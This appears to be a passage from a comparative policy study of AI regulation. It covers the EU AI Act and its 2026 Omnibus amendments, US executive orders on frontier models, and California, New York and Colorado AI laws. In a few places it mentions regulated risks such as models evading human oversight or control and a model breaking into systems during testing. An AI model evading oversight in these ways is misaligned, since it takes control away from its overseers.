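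This trigger gives providers some control over which rules apply to them, because they describe the system's purpose. The Commission tries to limit this control in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a company whose examples or marketing promote such uses. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a hiring tool can also take on the duties of a provider.

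Before selling the hiring tool, the provider must set up a risk management system, examine the training data for bias, prepare technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also build in automatic logging and achieve suitable accuracy and security. For hiring and most other listed uses, the provider then assesses its own compliance, without a notified body, under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, compares the documentation with the legal requirements, and checks its design process and monitoring plan. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

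Unlike the developer of a GM maize, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product and can start selling it without outside approval. It must keep a file that an inspector may ask for later. Prior approval for every hiring tool would be slow and expensive, and inspectors can still punish false declarations. But a company has an interest in finding its own product fair, and technical standards are least helpful for judging fairness.

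After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*). If the tool began to rank older applicants lower after an update, this monitoring should reveal the change, and the provider would have to correct it. Employers must also put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that they are using the tool.

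### Models without a fixed purpose

Rules triggered by intended use work poorly for a model that can draft letters, write code and rank job applicants. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these general-purpose AI models. The Council's position of December 2022 would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Its officials had been working on this well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, but the release made the work much more urgent. Parliament's position of June 2023 added duties for developers of "foundation models". That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and argued for codes of conduct instead.

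The December 2023 compromise created two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

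A model belongs to the second group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once the model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*), a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate a standard language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text), then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. But the total also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If these added 1.2 × 10^24 operations, the model would exceed the threshold.

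Recital 111 of the Act gives the legislators' reasoning. They thought a model's full abilities might become clear only after its release, and they regarded compute as one relevant approximation available earlier. They expected the European Commission to adjust the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improved, and to add tests of capability. The Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

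Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not create such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can operate. The legal test is therefore capability, and the compute threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case. Whether compute is a good proxy for capability is disputed.

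The Act states the duties for these models in general terms, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to draft a Code of Practice with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Code appeared in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must set its own limit in advance on the systemic risk it will accept, and may release a model only if the remaining risk is within that limit. It must also report on each model to the AI Office, a unit of the Commission that can question the limit.

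Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but signing does not give it the presumption of conformity that official standards give. A company that refuses has the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance another way.

### The framings behind the parts

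The high-risk list mostly reflects the present-harms framing. It includes hiring, credit, policing and migration, where researchers and campaigners had already raised concerns about discrimination and surveillance, and several of the prohibitions address the same concerns. But the remedy is far from what DAIR wanted, because job applicants have no say in whether an employer uses hiring software, and the software's provider judges whether it is fair.

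The rules on systemic risk come closest to the catastrophe framing. The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with making weapons and loss of human control, alongside bias and disinformation. The Act lets companies train the most powerful models but requires them to manage the risks, whereas MIRI would stop the training. The productive-force framing appears in the Act's support for small companies and in "regulatory sandboxes", where developers can test systems under official supervision.

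*What problems is the AI act solving?* argues that the EU's portrayal of AI as both an opportunity and a threat calls for sorting it into risk categories. This portrayal plausibly explains why the EU neither banned AI nor left it unregulated. But EU law had long sorted medical devices into risk classes, so the categories could equally have come from existing legal practice. Framing better explains how uses are assigned to the categories, such as why hiring software is high-risk and a spam filter is not.

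The rules on general-purpose models are stronger evidence that risk framing can affect the form a law takes, because legislators added a new trigger for regulation as public attention turned to powerful models. But a simpler reason for the rules is that a law based on intended use left a gap for models with no particular use. Legislators would have had to fill that gap whether or not they feared catastrophe.

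### The turn towards competitiveness

By 2025 many European politicians worried more about falling behind in AI than about regulating it too little. The European Liberal Forum's *Designing Europe's Future* (2025) praises the Act's intentions but criticizes its unclear rules and heavy reporting requirements, which could put off investors and innovators. It recommends that the EU aim for technological leadership and stop trying to set rules for the world. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply when the study appeared that November, so its claims about their burden were largely predictions.

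The Commission first gave up a liability directive that it had proposed in 2022 to help people who sued over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. Euronews' *AI Act* reported in July 2024 that consumer groups supported the proposal and that Parliament would work on it despite lobbying. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

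The missing directive would have mattered most to a rejected job applicant at the start of a case. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination. But the applicant may need information about the software to establish those facts.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending and simplifying the Act itself in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need safety checks from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

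The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The Commission was also late. Its classification guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but it opened a consultation on a draft only on 19 May, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Some of this delay followed from the law's design. An analysis published by PubAffairs Bruxelles finds that the Act differs from other EU digital laws in how much it leaves for later, including definitions and solutions.

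The standards for high-risk AI were not ready in 2026, so the EU postponed the rules and let companies go on selling the systems. By contrast, European governments halted approvals of GM crops in 1999 when they found the crop rules inadequate.

A system that reaches the market before the new dates is also exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Once the provider has sold one unit, the exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting those duties, although few AI products stay unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

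The Omnibus made other changes:

- Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.
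- The AI Office supervises more systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group and those embedded in very large online platforms.
- The Commission loses its power to approve a code of practice through a binding act.

One addition made the Act stricter by banning, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for these purposes, and also any other system on which users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company with a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by stating a harmless purpose. Here the European Union moved away from regulating systems by their intended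 use and towards regulating them by what they can do.

### Silicon Valley assumptions and precaution

Oleart and Flores Moleón see the Omnibus as a continuation of the EU's earlier policy. They compared the 2019 ethics guidelines, the Act and the Code of Practice by coding passages on eight dimensions, including what future is desired, who is responsible, and whether AI appears as a problem or a solution. They found that the EU's approach gradually narrowed. The guidelines included social and environmental well-being, and warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning. The Act calls AI "human-centric" without defining the term, and assigns responsibility to "providers and deployers" without mentioning the power of the largest companies. The Code treats trust largely as a matter of reports, tests and audits.

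In their view, this reflects Silicon Valley's assumption that AI is generally beneficial and that its risks can be managed technically. That assumption, they argue, makes the companies partners in regulation and leaves little room to ask who should control AI. Both the Act, which lets companies assess their own hiring tools, and the Code, which lets them choose their own risk limits, support this argument.

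Other parts of the argument are weaker. They write that the Act does not acknowledge AI's environmental impact, but the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption. They also note that technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other sector. This makes influence likely, but a close reading of official texts cannot show which provisions the lobbying changed. Finally, most product law assumes that a product is worth having if its makers control the risks, so legislators could as easily have taken that assumption from existing rules, such as those on lifts, as from Silicon Valley.

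Critics who defend the original Act see the Omnibus as a break with it. Oleart and Flores Moleón quote civil society groups and trade unions that called the wider package, which also covers data protection, "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The groups were judging the Commission's proposal, before legislators added the ban on nudification apps.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Oleart and Flores Moleón cite, associates EU regulation with the precautionary principle. Much of the Act fits her view. It bans some practices, imposes duties before anyone has proved harm in a particular case, and presumes that the largest models pose systemic risk. The Act satisfies the weak version of the principle in the Rio Declaration. It is less precautionary than the EU has been with GM crops, because a provider can usually start selling a high-risk system on the basis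 of its own assessment, and because the EU postponed the duties when the standards were late.

These two readings are more compatible than they seem, because the EU has been cautious about particular uses of AI and about the most powerful models while remaining optimistic about AI as a whole. European law on genetically modified crops never separated particular uses from the technology as a whole in this way.

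### What the changes did to the form

Most of the Omnibus changed when the rules apply or how burdensome they are. Hiring software will still be high-risk because of its intended use, and its provider will still have to assess it before sale. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. Moving machinery to another law changes little if the Commission copies the requirements faithfully. The withdrawn directive would have strengthened the courts' role after harm occurs, but it had never become law, so withdrawing it did not change the existing form of regulation.

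Two changes affected the Act's form. The nudification ban introduced a trigger based partly on foreseeable outputs, and the AI Office took over some decisions from national authorities. Both are modest compared with the addition of general-purpose models in 2023, which gave the Act a second kind of trigger before it passed.

The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how companies and inspectors will apply them. If the EU postponed them again in 2027, it would be harder to argue that only their timing had changed.

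| Feature | Prohibited practices | High-risk uses | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed practice; for nudification, also foreseeable outputs without adequate safeguards | Intended use, including use as a safety component | Capability, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Timing | Before sale and during use | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Throughout the model's life, without prior approval |
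| Burden of proof | The authority shows a breach | The provider documents compliance, usually by assessing itself | The provider assesses and reduces risks, and must rebut the presumption to escape the category |
| Grounds | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
| Decision-maker | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The provider first, then the same authorities; notified bodies for some products | The Commission, through the AI Office |

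## US federal policy on AI

The United States has no general law on AI comparable to the EU's AI Act. Presidents have made most federal AI policy through executive orders, which direct federal agencies. An order can bind private companies only if an existing statute allows it, and the next president can revoke the order.

Before 2023, federal officials mostly applied existing laws to AI. The FDA, for example, reviewed medical devices that used AI under its ordinary device rules. In 2020, during President Trump's first term, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, told regulators not to take a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. It also asked them to consider voluntary standards before writing new rules.

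President Biden's officials were more worried about discrimination, but they used similar instruments. Their Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) had no legal force, and the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 was voluntary. Fifteen leading companies then made safety commitments, which were also voluntary. Nelson writes in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* that the administration relied mainly on existing laws and the cooperation of industry, in keeping with America's traditional restraint in regulating technology. She led the work on the Blueprint, so she had no obvious reason to understate its novelty. Up to this point, two administrations that framed AI differently had chosen much the same form of regulation, which counts against the selection claim.

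### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order referred to AI's "promise and peril" and listed problems including fraud, discrimination, worker displacement and threats to national security, so it contained all three framings of AI. It mostly directed agencies to write guidance or use their existing powers.

The main exception was a reporting duty for companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, a developer had to report if it used more than 10^26 operations to train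 a model. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with one trillion parameters would reach this level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

A developer whose model exceeded the threshold had to tell the department about its training plans, its safety test results and how it protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. The developer did not have to pass the tests or wait for permission to release the model.

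In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order, so companies had little reason to base their plans on it.

### Leadership, dominance and the states

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed an order on "removing barriers to American leadership" in AI. In it, he described government policy as holding back American AI and set the goal of "global AI dominance". He relied on his general authority over the executive branch and placed no requirements on developers. He asked officials for an action plan and an immediate review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

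Some of that work survived the review. When OMB rewrote its guidance on how agencies use AI, it kept minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" uses, which, as Nelson notes, include risk assessments of individuals. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had set up to test advanced models, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and continued testing them. Parts of the policy thus outlasted its framing, although neither the guidance nor the institute put a duty on developers.

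The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, presented AI as a contest with other countries, in which regulation and a shortage of data centres and electricity might slow America down. It recommended more than 90 actions for federal agencies to carry out under their existing powers. Developers in general had no new duties, but those selling to the government did. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 order that stops federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The plan also recommended that federal experts evaluate powerful models for national security risks, so the administration was still concerned about those risks.

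The plan's argument fits the productive-force framing. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that advocates of this framing draw on Silicon Valley's libertarian outlook. But President Reagan's White House made a similar case for biotechnology in 1986, so Trump's officials may have taken the argument from Silicon Valley or from a longer American habit of treating new technologies as a competition with other countries.

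As states passed their own AI laws, the administration came to see these laws as the next barrier. In May 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) reports that the attempt failed after Republican senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

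Trump tried again to limit state AI laws in December 2025, with an executive order. The stated reason was the cost of complying with many different state laws, and the order called for companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, asked the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, because that takes an act of Congress, a federal regulation authorized by statute, or a court ruling. Developers therefore still had to obey state laws, including California's on the most advanced models.

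### Testing before release

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. *The White House has a plan for AI regulation* (Kim, 2026) reports that the framework had about half a dozen guiding principles, and its headline says the plan "starts with keeping states out of it". *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce as topics, but not catastrophic risk.

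Weeks later, officials' worries shifted to Claude Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of Wall Street chief executives to warn them about the model, according to Fortune (2026). In an interview that month, Trump agreed that AI could "probably" undermine confidence in the banks and said there should be government safeguards, according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026).

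Officials drafted an order on testing the most powerful models, but on 21 May Trump called off the signing. He told reporters that he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts included a request for access to new models 90 days before release, which the final order shortened to 30 days.

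The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), combines the productive-force framing with a security problem. Trump attributes America's lead to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", then says that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. The arrangement has several steps:

- Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations, and determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
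- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level. A developer can ask about a model it is still building.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

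All of this is voluntary for developers. The order names no particular statute as its authority and states that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

Biden's reporting duty depended on the compute used to train a model, while Trump's order depends on the model's measured ability. Measured ability matches officials' concerns more closely because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. But the test is classified, so developers cannot check their own models against it. It also covers only cyber operations, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

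Three days after signing the order, Trump also replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the new memorandum requires vendors to get government approval before disabling or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on. Eight leading AI companies had agreed in May to put their models on the military's classified networks. As a customer, the government can therefore make demands of these companies that it has no power to make as a regulator.

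### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties proposed stronger rules in 2026. The most detailed proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June. It would require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to cover risks from models used inside the company, such as a model getting around human oversight.

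For three years, the bill would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. He has a point about development, because during those three years states could not add safeguards that Congress had left out.

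Other proposals would have gone further than publication. The table includes a draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and two bills from *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Require public safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day |
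| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks, including loss of control |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Draft from Senate negotiators | Impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws |

None of them had enough support to pass by mid-September. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Republicans wanted industry to help write any standard, and their leaders pointed to a crowded timetable. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November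 election.

### What Trump said and what changed

*Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but ‘as little as possible’* (Subramanian) describes a July interview in which Trump said that "you need some guardrails". On 14 September, after the industry warned about its own most advanced models, he called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China.

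Two weeks later, Trump and several technology executives signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, independent external auditors, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Some of them were already doing these things or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though its text included the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. He promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth.

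On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that it answers to him and his chief of staff, and that he described its purpose as keeping America in the lead while protecting Americans' interests. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that it is also meant to prevent overregulation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the government's personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission, the only one of the three that regulates private companies.

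The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one leader is building a system for reporting them. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Congress has not passed a general law requiring such reports.

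In November, Trump returned to roughly his July position. Early in the month, Reuters quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the bad elements of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The president's "hoax" remark departed from what he had said before, and his November statements changed his position less than they might seem to. Throughout the year, he treated a lead over China as the main goal and accepted only safeguards that he thought would not endanger it. Federal policy became more concerned with security during 2026, but the timing of that change did not match his descriptions of the risk. He signed the order on testing three months before he called the danger a hoax, and he signed the accord two weeks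 after the remark.

### The comparison with 1986

Trump's AI policy closely resembles the Coordinated Framework in some ways. Both administrations feared holding back a young industry, and Trump's claim that the government already had enough power over AI companies is a blunter version of the 1986 argument for relying on existing laws.

But existing law gave regulators more control over GM crops than it gives them over AI models. USDA could refuse a permit for a field trial, and EPA could keep a pesticidal plant off the market. No federal agency has a comparable general power over the release of an AI model. FDA can keep unsafe medical devices off the market, including those that contain AI, but most other laws that apply to AI are enforced after someone has been hurt or deceived.

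In an order of June 2026, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal law on computer crime generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so it fits poorly if a model breaks into a system during a test without anyone telling it to. Plant pest law also fit engineered maize poorly, but USDA wrote a regulation that stretched it to cover most early GM crops.

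The crop policy lasted mainly because USDA issued binding rules under the Coordinated Framework within about a year. The framework itself was probably no harder to revoke than an executive order, but later officials spent years trying to replace the rules, and a judge annulled their 2020 version. The nearest equivalent for AI, the Commerce Department's proposed regulation on quarterly reports, had not been finalized when Trump took office, so he could end the policy without having to replace a binding rule and defend the replacement in court.

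Presidents of both parties kept the Coordinated Framework for biotechnology, but Biden's AI order became an election issue within a year. Trump's revocation of the order on his first day in office looks like an example of Mahoney's reactive sequences. White House officials still describe Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

### Executive orders and lock-in

Some executive orders have lasted, because a president can easily repeal an order but may not want to. President Clinton's 1993 order on how the White House reviews regulations survived several changes of party, and agencies organised their work around it.

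The reporting duty in Biden's executive order had little time to gain defenders. It applied to very few companies and needed only a small staff, so set-up costs were low. No foreign government or trading partner depended on the reports, and the Republican promise to repeal the order discouraged anyone from investing in it. The duty therefore largely lacked Pierson's conditions for increasing returns. The testing centre at NIST did better, probably because its staff had rare skills and both administrations wanted to know what the models could do.

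Trump's own orders have the same weakness, so the arrangement for early access to models could end as quickly as Biden's reports did. It might last longer if companies come to value the NSA's help in finding dangerous abilities, or if the operators of banks and power grids come to rely on seeing new models early.

Congress passed no general law on AI safety under Trump or Biden, and that absence has lasted much longer than any of these orders. It has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. The lack of a general law is itself a form of regulation because it determines who must prove what. If no law requires approval, a company can release a model, and anyone who objects has to find an existing law that the company has broken.

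It is harder to say whether this form is locked in. Trump and Johnson choose it because they believe regulation would help China. In Congress it is closer to locked in, since members of both parties have written bills to change it, but the bills stall partly over whether to override state laws. Companies want one national standard, while many safety advocates would rather keep the state laws than accept a weak federal one. Each new state law gives advocates more to lose from a federal override, but it also gives companies more reason to accept a strict federal law in exchange for the override.

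The next Congress will provide a better test. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. If he vetoed a bill because he thought it was bad for the country, that would be evidence of disagreement over regulation, not of lock-in.

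### Federal policy at the end of 2026

Federal policy now treats ordinary uses of AI differently from the most advanced models. A hiring tool that discriminates can break civil rights law, whatever technology it uses. Developers of frontier models have also been asked to cooperate with the government before release, but they can refuse. An agreement to cooperate might still have some legal effect, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers and could argue that breaking a public safety promise is deceptive.

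| Feature | Ordinary uses of AI | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conduct or a product that an existing law already covers | Ability in cyber operations, as judged by the NSA |
| Timing | Mostly after harm, but before sale for some products, such as medical devices | Up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners, if the developer agrees |
| Burden of proof | Usually the regulator, prosecutor or injured person | No one has to prove safety; developers promise audits and may offer access |
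| Grounds | Those in existing law, such as discrimination, deception and product safety | Mainly national security |
| Decision-maker | Existing agencies and the courts | The NSA decides which models are covered; the developer decides whether to release them |

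## US state laws and lawsuits on AI

With no general federal law on AI, American states passed their own laws. *Regulatory Tipping Point* (Fischer, 2026) compares the resulting patchwork to American data protection law, where states also did more than the federal government. California's and New York's AI laws address catastrophes that the most powerful models might cause, while Colorado's addresses discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. By December 2026, federal attempts to override such laws had not succeeded.

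### California's vetoed bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, and computing that cost more than $100 million (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol.

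The protocol had to include tests for "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after testing, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations.

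Developers would still have judged the risk themselves, without asking for a licence. But the attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care, and the maximum penalty would have risen with the size of the model. If the computing for a model cost $150 million, the developer could have been fined up to $15 million for a first violation that harmed people or property, and up to $45 million for a later one.

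Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) accepted that catastrophe was a proper concern for the state and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. A law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, he argued, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

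### The law California enacted

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed California's SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold he had criticised, regardless of where people use them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
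| Harm in question | Mass casualties or, in some cases, $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Before release | Test the model and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
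| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

A legislative analysis by the California State Assembly called an earlier version of SB 53 "light-touch", which is fair because the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. But it has to explain its decision and follow its own framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't follow the framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection.

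Developers below the revenue limit have fewer duties. A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto therefore explain only part of what changed. He had asked for evidence, and by 2025 legislators could cite a report on frontier AI from a working group he had convened. SB 53 also requires a state department to review the definitions every year. But if compute had been his decisive objection, he would have had reason to veto SB 53 too. The burden on companies probably mattered more. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

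### New York and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and gave oversight to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

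Colorado's 2024 AI law resembled the high-risk part of the EU's AI Act. It covered AI systems that make, or substantially help to make, "consequential decisions" in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Software that ranks job applicants would have been high-risk in both places, but Colorado gave the employer a larger share of the duties. The employer had to assess the tool's impact, tell applicants about it and let rejected applicants appeal. Both the seller and the employer had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

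These rules never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it. They postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments and relies mainly on notices, explanations for people who receive an adverse decision, and a chance of human review. Like the EU with its Omnibus, Colorado eased the requirements before they took effect but still bases coverage on how someone uses the software.

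### The framings in the laws

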